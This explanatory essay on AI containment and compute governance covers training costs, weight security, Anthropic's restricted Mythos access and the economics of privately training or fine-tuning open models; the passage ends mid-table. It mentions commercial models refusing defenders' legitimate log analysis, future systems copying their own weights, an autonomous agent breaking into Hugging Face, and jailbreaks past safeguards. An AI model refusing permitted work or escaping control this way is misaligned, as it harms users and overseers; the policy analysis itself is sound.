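# Containing Dangerous AI Capabilities After They Are Built, and the Role of Controls on Computing Power

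## What it takes to build, copy and run a powerful AI model

Some abilities of advanced AI systems, such as finding ways into computer networks or helping to design biological weapons, could do great harm if misused. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether anyone can contain these abilities once a developer has built a system with them. Some think a few companies and governments can keep such a system to themselves. Others argue that anyone with enough money can rent computing power and train a similar system in private, and that finished systems spread anyway. Within this second group, some want governments to prevent the training of dangerous systems, and others want society to prepare for their arrival. Much of the disagreement depends on how developers make AI models and what it takes to copy and run them.

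### Training, weights and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To set the weights, a developer passes enormous amounts of text, images and computer code through the network, compares its predictions with the real data, and lets an algorithm adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions of this process, called training, the network can write programs or answer questions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to training (data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute") and adds the skilled people who combine them. The compute comes from specialised chips, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company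 Nvidia, and data centres connect thousands of these chips together.

Inference means running the finished model without changing its weights. When a user sends a request, the chips combine it with the weights to produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Training a powerful model takes far more hardware than running it. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, a Japanese gaming site reported (ずんこ。, 2026, *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた*). By contrast, a single server can run Kimi K3, a very large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (vLLM, 2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used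 program for running models, recommends a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. The number of chips depends on their memory, because together they must hold all the model's weights and still have room to work. Kimi K3 barely fits on eight B300s, and it needs at least sixteen B200s, which have less memory.

Training begins with a long general round called pre-training. Developers then improve the result with fine-tuning and other methods, together called post-training. Sastry and colleagues note that post-training typically takes much less compute than pre-training. Its share is growing, however. In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Post-training can therefore be a large undertaking, but it starts from existing weights, so anyone who has those weights can skip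 the pre-training that produced them.

### The weights as a file

A model's weights are stored as a file, and its size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bits used for each. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the technical description of the model, gives 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored at about 4 bits each. At 4 bits per weight, the file would be 1.4 terabytes. The published file is about 1.56 terabytes because some parts use a more precise format. Barnett puts the top open models at around one terabyte, which is smaller than Kimi K3 but of the same order of magnitude. A file of this size fits on an ordinary external hard drive and takes about three and a half hours to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second.

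The largest AI data centre known to the research group Epoch AI in mid-2026 had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and had cost about $35 billion. A model trained in such a data centre can be stored on a drive that fits in a coat pocket.

A model rarely exists as a single copy. Barnett points out that ordinary training spreads many instances of the weights over different chips, and that developers save numerous intermediate versions. A company that wants to guard its model therefore has many copies to protect from the start. Developers of the leading closed models do not generally publish model sizes, but Barnett thinks it very likely that a copy of a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster small enough to escape any monitoring.

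### Measuring a training run

Rules about training need a unit. The usual one is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and the size of a run is the total number it takes:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of time in use × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a chip the field uses as its yardstick, serves as an example. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists it at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Much training uses 16-bit numbers, which halves the rate to about 990 trillion. No chip works at full rate all the time, because it has to wait for data from memory and from its neighbours. For one large class of models on H100s, *Dion3* (2026), a paper on training methods, treats 40% of the theoretical maximum as typical. One H100 then delivers

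990 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour.

Three amounts of training compute give a sense of this number's scale. The smallest is 10²³ FLOP. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* reports that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took less than that. The second is 10²⁶ FLOP. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above that level, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the biggest training run it knew of in mid-2026. At 40% use, the time each would take is as follows.

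| H100 chips | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 year | 1,000 years | 5,000 years |
| 2,048 | 34 hours | 4 years | 20 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 10 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 1 month | 5 months |

The top row shows the asymmetry most clearly. A handful of chips can run a leading model today, but would need many lifetimes to train one. The left-hand column shows why it is risky to rely on this asymmetry too much, since a specialised model can be very good at one thing with little compute. Heim and colleagues conclude that compute may be the wrong tool for governing such narrow, dangerous models.

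These figures will change. Newer chips do more operations per second than the H100, and training with 8-bit numbers can as much as double the rate, so a given amount of training compute takes fewer chips every year. But the training compute of leading language models is also growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

The formula also covers only one run, and developers make many. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. By the formula, that fleet could finish a run of Grok 4's size in little more than a week if it did nothing else. In practice, research and training used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and inference used the other half. Epoch AI's earlier work found that in 2024 most of the research and training compute went to experiments,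 and the rest to the final training of released models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a single very large run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, leaving fewer for customers and experiments. A newcomer who copies known methods can presumably skip some of the experiments, but it is hard to tell from outside how many.

A few chips are enough to run a model, but inference takes half of a company's compute because of the volume of answers. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per token for every weight it uses. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for any one token, so each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. An answer of 10,000 tokens, including the reasoning that such models write out before they reply, takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes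 as much compute as some 250 billion answers of that length, or about 250 for each of the roughly one billion people who use OpenAI's products.

### Open models, closed models and two meanings of containment

What outsiders can do with a model depends on whether they have the weights. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, usually for a fee, so the developer sees their requests and can refuse them or shut an account. Leung explains in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* that anyone may download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. They may also train it further.

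A company can first keep a model's weights private and later release them. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, people could use it only through the company's own products and interface. By November 5, the weights were on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Moonshot could still close its own service, but it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded, so any precaution had to come before the release. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it released the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Anyone who has the weights can resume the training, so it is uncertain how long such a gap in a model's skills lasts.

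"Containment" has two meanings in writing about AI. In this dispute, it means keeping an existing capability away from people who would misuse it. In engineering, it means confining a running system, for instance on a computer with no internet connection, so that it cannot act where its operators do not want it to. A company can succeed at one and fail at the other. Someone could steal the weights of a perfectly confined system, and a model that only one company holds may still do damage on that company's own network. However, Barnett discusses future systems that might acquire computing resources and copy their own weights to new servers. Failing to confine such a system would also put a copy beyond its developer's control.

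### Where control can act

A government or a company can intervene at five points between the factory that makes a chip and the person who types a request.

- Chip sale: a government can forbid the export of advanced AI chips to certain buyers, as the United States began to do with China in October 2022.
- Cloud access: a company that rents out chips over a network can establish who its customers are, a "know-your-customer" check, and turn some of them away.
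- Training run: a law can require developers to report any run above a set number of FLOP, or ban such runs altogether.
- Weights: a developer can guard the file against theft and decide who, if anyone, gets a copy.
- Use: the developer of a closed model can screen users and requests, and block the dangerous ones.

Developers already routinely control how their models are used, and competitors' test results show it. Moonshot compared Kimi K3 with American models on 80 programming tasks, including some on computer security. Ten tasks triggered the security filter of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task, and a fallback took over on 13 others. These controls don't bind someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

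Controls on chips, cloud access and training runs work best against people who need many chips. A rule that prevents a group from assembling 10,000 chips won't stop a group that has a copy of the weights and needs only eight chips to run the model. Barnett concludes that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to find and monitor even small clusters, which may be prohibitively difficult.

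Eight chips can run a copy of the model, but they do not give their owner what a large company gets from it. Even on sixteen newer chips, vLLM measured about 118 tokens per second for a single user of Kimi K3, or 370 with an added technique for speeding up the output. Someone who wants thousands of copies working on a problem still needs a data centre, as does someone who wants to run a model for longer so that it can solve harder problems. Barnett allows that a capability that becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference may be feasible only on large clusters, which would already be monitored under the regime he proposes.

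## The case that a finished model can be kept in few hands

A few chips can run a copy of a dangerous model, so keeping the model in few hands means stopping copies from getting out and deciding who may use the original. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who now leads Microsoft's AI division, has made perhaps the best-known argument for trying to do this.

*The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, uses "containment" broadly to mean the ability to control, limit and if necessary shut down a technology. The book finds history discouraging because useful technologies get cheaper, people copy them, and they spread. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, but they need rare materials and a great deal of money. Suleyman still concludes that containment must be possible, because otherwise either powerful tools will spread freely and lead to catastrophe, or governments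 will create a surveillance state to prevent that. This is an argument that containment is necessary, and it leaves open whether containment will work.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) applies the argument to AI systems that far exceed human ability and keep improving themselves. He uses "contain" to mean secure and control, which is closer to the engineering sense of the word. He thinks every company, start-up and government would have to contain these systems permanently, and that "bad actors" and garage tinkerers add to the problem. He admits that nobody he has met in the field "has a reassuring answer" to how this could be done. He proposes building systems that are easier to contain, with limited autonomy and a specific purpose such as medical diagnosis. He concedes that less safe designs might develop faster, and that preventing this would take coordination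 between companies and governments.

### Keeping capabilities from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set the more limited goal of keeping dangerous capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect superpowers to have advanced AI and to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. Terrorists are less predictable, so the strategy is to deny them these capabilities. In this version, the "few hands" include several governments and their companies, China's among them.

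Suppose that a terrorist group wants an AI system that can help it design a pathogen. It could train a model, steal one, or use a company's service under false pretences. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a line of defence against each:

- Compute security: governments license sales of advanced chips, inspect data centres and require chips to report their location, so that the group cannot assemble enough hardware.
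- Information security: companies guard the weights against hackers and against their own staff.
- AI security: companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and comes out, and check who their customers are.

Each line of defense also backs up the others. A thief who copies the weights still needs chips to run them, and a customer who gets past a filter can still lose their account. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a threat can get through only if the holes line up.

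If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody has to steal them, and the model's refusals and the company's customer checks no longer constrain anyone. Only the controls on chips remain, and they are weak against someone who needs just eight chips. Hendrycks and colleagues think publishing such weights may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, and they propose an international ban on releasing models with the skills of an expert virologist. They hope China would agree, since Washington has worked with Moscow and Beijing on weapons of mass destruction before, for its own safety.

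They also do not expect companies to stop a superpower from stealing the weights, since security that strong could take years of extreme focus. At most American AI companies, they write, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and expelling them would send that talent abroad. They therefore aim to protect the weights from well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. The plan can still work after a foreign state steals the weights, but only if that state guards its copy as carefully as the company should have guarded the original.

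### Guarding the weights

The usual scale for this kind of protection comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level (SL) to withstand each:

| Level | Attacker it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity |
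| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, says the researchers identified 38 ways to attack and estimated how feasible each would be for each class. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the original report.

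To protect a finished model, the developer first reduces the number of copies and the number of people and programs that can read them, then hardens the systems that hold the remaining copies. One option is to cap how fast data can leave those systems. At one megabit per second, a file the size of Kimi K3's would take about 144 days to copy out, but because text is compact, the same connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens per second to customers. A cap would not stop an employee from carrying out a copy on a drive.

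A model that serves customers also has to be reachable from the internet. When the study appeared, SecurityWeek reported the study's warning that current methods were unlikely to secure future models that need an internet connection. Disconnecting the model would be safer, but the company couldn't then sell access to it.

Developers have not published where they stand on the RAND scale, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether any leading company could stop a determined state. Developers seem not to have reached Security Level 5 (SL5) yet, since Nevo calls for a national effort to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first version of the requirements.

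The know-how behind a model is harder to guard than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. Stolen know-how does not provide a finished model, but it could help a competitor build one sooner.

A lack of reported thefts would be weak evidence that the weights are safe. A state agency that copied them would try to hide the theft, and if the theft were discovered, nobody could verify that the agency had deleted every copy.

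### Restricting access

The developer of a closed model also has to decide what each customer may do with it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them to decline dangerous requests and runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look harmful. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse afterwards.

Blocking only attackers is hard because defenders often ask for the same thing. Someone looking for flaws in a program may intend to repair them or to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to block such ambiguous requests, plus a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past the safeguards. With a wide margin, a small failure is more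 likely to let through something harmless, but the classifiers also interrupt honest users' work.

Anthropic therefore loosens the safeguards for people it has vetted. Since October 6, 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
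| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Individuals applying for the first tier must provide a government photo ID and describe the work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Organisations in the Red Team tier must attest to background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. They must also give evidence that they do red-team testing, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier. Every tier bans uses such as extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference.

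The lowest tier isn't "few hands" in any ordinary sense, but it still excludes people who won't give their names, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time. Whether that is enough depends on how well Anthropic can tell false applications from true ones, and the program's published rules don't show how often it gets this wrong.

Some customers can use a restricted model's results without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) announced products that run the model in the background and return only a particular output, such as a suggested repair or a security alert, so the customer cannot ask the model for an attack.

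### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

The fullest test of restricted access so far began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company had used it to find thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs.

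Anthropic instead offered Mythos to defenders. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

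The restriction failed in a small way on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) said they had not used it for cybersecurity, and quoted Anthropic as saying it was investigating possible access through an outside vendor's systems. The reports describe people using the service, not stealing the weights, so Anthropic could in principle shut them out. But the group had got in through one of the extra access points that sharing a model creates, and the public learned of it two weeks later from the press.

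A head start for defenders protects only the software that is repaired in time, and finding flaws has proved easier than repairing them. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Repairs to open-source software went more slowly. Of 1,752 suspected serious flaws that reviewers had checked, 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers, often volunteers, asked it to slow down. Anthropic says these early figures probably miss some repairs, but it also considers the low number a sign of a real problem.

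On June 2, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. Anthropic was trying to give defenders more time, and did not expect to keep the capability to itself.

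A week later, Anthropic released the next version as two models that differed only in their safeguards. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had stronger safeguards than Claude Mythos 5, which was for a small number of Glasswing partners. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

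Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process, and that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable had found in the Amazon report. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

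Mythos 5 returned on June 26 for a set of American organisations (about 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing.

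The episode is good evidence for one part of the containment case, that a developer that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw the model worldwide within hours. Moonshot could not do this with Kimi K3. The episode is weaker evidence that this control is precise, because an order about foreigners also cut off every American user.

Other developers and later Mythos versions have followed the same pattern. OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on April 30, according to the security site AppSec Santa (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. As of December 2026, vetted security teams and biologists can use Claude Mythos 5.2, while everyone else can use Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos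 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

### Whom withholding delays

Anthropic's head start is useful only if it delays attackers more than defenders who aren't on the list. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, a developer already has a system that can be used for attack or defence, and chooses among four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with hardly any safeguards. The choice affects sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers who act only when access is easy, and many scattered defenders.

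If the developer withholds the model, adversaries (S) and defenders (D) look for substitutes. They may build one, steal one, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a competitor's release. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. A second number, ρ, discounts the future: the higher it is, the less later years count. The expected discounted time that group *i* spends with the capability is then

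A_i = λ_i / [ρ(λ_i + ρ)].

This quantity always rises with λ_i, which gives the central proposition:

A_S > A_D exactly when λ_S > λ_D.

Withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. In Commey's illustrative example, adversaries wait 1.05 years on average, defenders wait 1.43 years, and ρ is 0.35. Adversaries then have the capability for 73% of the maximum discounted time and defenders for 67%.

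The proposition compares two groups under one policy, but the decision to release the model depends on what release would add. If the model is withheld, a group still lacks a substitute after *t* years with probability e^(−λt), so an immediate release would have raised its chance of having the capability by that amount. With the same example rates and a horizon of one year, the increase is 39 percentage points for sophisticated adversaries, 50 for defenders and nearly 100 for opportunistic attackers. The best reason to withhold a model may therefore be to keep it from amateurs and petty criminals, who, unlike state agencies, have almost no other way to get the capability.

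Withholding a model helps most when there are many such attackers, when sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes, and when a release would do irreversible damage. It does more harm when adversaries already have an equivalent model and many defenders do not. Withholding it then takes nothing from those adversaries and leaves the defenders without a tool, so only preventing misuse by other people can justify it.

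Early access for defenders, the policy closest to Project Glasswing, has its own condition. The selected defenders must finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If they finish at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)].

With Commey's example rates (μ = 2.5, λ_S = 0.95), a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow repairs and quick adversaries (μ = 0.5, λ_S = 4), it succeeds 11% of the time, and lengthening it hardly helps. This is why the backlog of open-source repairs in May matters, though it doesn't provide a value for μ.

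Commey also compared the four policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the input ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access did best in 32.3% of combinations with wider ranges and in 7.7% with narrower ones. The effect of opportunistic misuse is more informative. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter.

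The model assumes that access is all or nothing and that the two groups search independently, which limits what one can conclude from it. A public release such as Kimi K3 breaks the second assumption, because everyone with enough hardware gets a substitute on the same day. The model also leaves out the possibility that a selected defender leaks the system, which is roughly what happened with Mythos.

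An incident from July 2026 shows how restrictions can hinder defenders. An autonomous AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, which wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM 5.2, a model it ran on its own hardware. OpenAI's investigation later identified IM1, a research model that only OpenAI had, as the main driver of the break-in. Commey cautions that one incident does not show how often providers turn away legitimate defenders. No one has measured λ_S or λ_D either, and λ_S would have to combine every route an adversary might take, from theft to training its own model.

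## The case that rented computing power makes private training possible

However well Anthropic guards its weights, it cannot stop somebody else from training a similar model. A group that does so never touches Anthropic's servers and has no account for Anthropic to shut. If the group can rent chips, it doesn't need a data centre either. The argument against containment runs as follows:

1. Anyone who can pay can rent AI chips by the hour.
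2. Developers have published the main training methods, and code and data are easy to copy.
3. A company that rents out chips need not know what its customers compute.
4. A paying customer can therefore train a model in private, without a copy of anyone else's.
5. So guarding one developer's model does not keep its capabilities from people who can afford to train another.

Most of these premises come up in Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a podcast interview, although nobody in it combines them in quite this way. Rob Wiblin, the host, doubts that controls on compute can work for long, and asks what would stop a developer from training overseas. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, grants much of this. Algorithms and data are stored on hard drives and are easy to copy. Cloud companies have built their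 business on not knowing what customers do, which is why Netflix can rent from Amazon, a direct competitor in video. But Heim thinks the cloud is a good place to intervene, because training takes so many chips and large cloud companies own most of them.

Renting a few chips is easy. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* offers chips by the hour with no contract, a one-hour minimum and a setup time of about 90 seconds. The premise about published methods needs more qualification, because the leading American companies had stopped publishing their newest algorithms by 2023. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have filled part of the gap by releasing technical reports along with their models' weights, so a newcomer can study how a recent and very capable model was made.

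### What a training run costs to rent

At the end of November 2026, an H100 rented for about $2.95 per hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At 40% utilization, one H100 delivers about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. Together, these figures give the following costs for a single successful run.

| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Chips needed for 90 days | Rental cost |
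|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.7 million | 325 | $2.1 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | 3,250 | $21 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | 32,500 | $207 million |

A run of Grok 4's size, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would cost about $1 billion on the same terms.

The price depends a good deal on who is renting and from whom. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found a much wider range, from $1.38 on small marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies. At the top price, the 10²⁶ run would cost about $860 million.

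Newer chips would finish the run sooner but wouldn't make it cheaper at these prices. A B200 cost $9.52 per hour in late November, more than three times as much as an H100, and by Nvidia's specifications it does only about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second.

Two developers have published enough data to check the table. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The model used 37 billion weights for each of 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the run used roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 30.8 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024.

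| Model | Chip-hours by the formula | Chip-hours reported | Cost at $2.95 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.3 million | 2.8 million | $8 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27 million | 31 million | $91 million |

Both runs took longer than the formula predicts, by 21% and 16%. The costs in the rental table are therefore a little too low, but of the right order of magnitude. DeepSeek's own widely quoted figure of $5.6 million is lower than the one here because the company assumed a price of $2 per hour.

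### What the rental bill leaves out

DeepSeek said its $5.6 million figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. Such work can cost more than the run itself, and Epoch AI estimates that it did for OpenAI in 2024.

Large runs also break down. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of them. Meta's engineers had built tools to find faults and restart quickly, so the company lost less than a tenth of its training time. A group without such engineers would presumably lose more time and pay rent on idle chips.

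The engineers are a large expense. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that staff made up between 29% and 49% of the cost of developing several well-known models, including GPT-4. General text data can be much cheaper. Hugging Face has published about 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. A group that trains in secret is also unlikely to worry about copyright. Specialised data, such as unpublished laboratory results, may not be for sale.

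Suppose that the final run uses a third of the project's compute and that staff account for 40% of the budget. The whole project then costs about five times as much as the final run, or roughly $10 million for a final run of 10²⁴ FLOP, $100 million for 10²⁵ and $1 billion for 10²⁶. These figures are probably nearer the top of the range than the middle, because a group that closely copies a published design could spend less on experiments.

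### Who could afford it

An individual with $10,000 can rent about 3,400 chip-hours, or 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is a two-hundredth of the smallest run in the table. Even GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 and is now far out of date, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and that would cost about $650,000 at today's rental price. Individuals can therefore train small models from scratch, but nothing close to the general models that worry people.

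Narrow models are the exception. A training run of 10²³ FLOP, more than the protein model AlphaFold 2 took, costs about $207,000, which a rich person or a small company could pay. Money is a weak barrier to training such models, but finding the data and knowing what to do with it is still difficult.

A well-funded private group can go much further. In the 2023 interview, Heim guessed that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. At the late-2026 price, two months on 1,000 H100s cost about $4.2 million, which many start-ups could raise. The run would use about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than DeepSeek-V3's training used. With $100 million, a group could attempt a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

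Private groups other than start-ups have had that kind of money too. A 1995 US Senate staff report put the assets of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, at over $1 billion. The sect also recruited scientists and ran its own laboratories for years. Very few terrorist groups have ever been so rich, but a malicious group that could pay for a large training run is not purely hypothetical.

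For a state-backed company, finding enough chips in one place is a bigger obstacle than the $207 million cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and probably a bigger one than the $1 billion cost of a run the size of Grok 4's. IntuitionLabs reports that Amazon offers clusters of up to 20,000 H100s or H200s. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would take nearly five months on 20,000 H100s, and Amazon would have to be willing and legally able to rent to the company. Chinese companies have used data centres in Southeast Asia for this purpose, and the US government is now trying to stop them.

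How capable a model these budgets would produce is less certain than how much compute they would buy. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table would be enough to match Claude Mythos. Grok 4 took five times the compute in the last row, and the largest training runs keep growing, but better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. On current evidence, a private group that trains a model from scratch could probably roughly match a leading model of 2024, or do somewhat better, but not rival the models that companies restrict today.

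### Starting from an open-weight model

The argument becomes much stronger if the renter starts from an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and pays only for the additional training.

DeepSeek's own work gives a sense of the saving. In early 2025 it turned DeepSeek-V3's base model into DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers and did far better at mathematics and programming. The company later reported in *Nature* that this took about 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at $2 per hour, which is 5% of what the base model took. As before, the figure excludes failed attempts and salaries. DeepSeek had published the base model's weights, so another group with enough skill could have done the same.

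Smaller changes cost far less. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so further training on a billion tokens, the equivalent of several thousand books, takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In principle, this would take 440 H100 hours and cost $1,300. A model this large has to be spread over many chips, and an inexperienced team would use them inefficiently, but even at ten times the cost, an individual could afford it.

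| Starting point | Example | Rental cost at $2.95 per hour |
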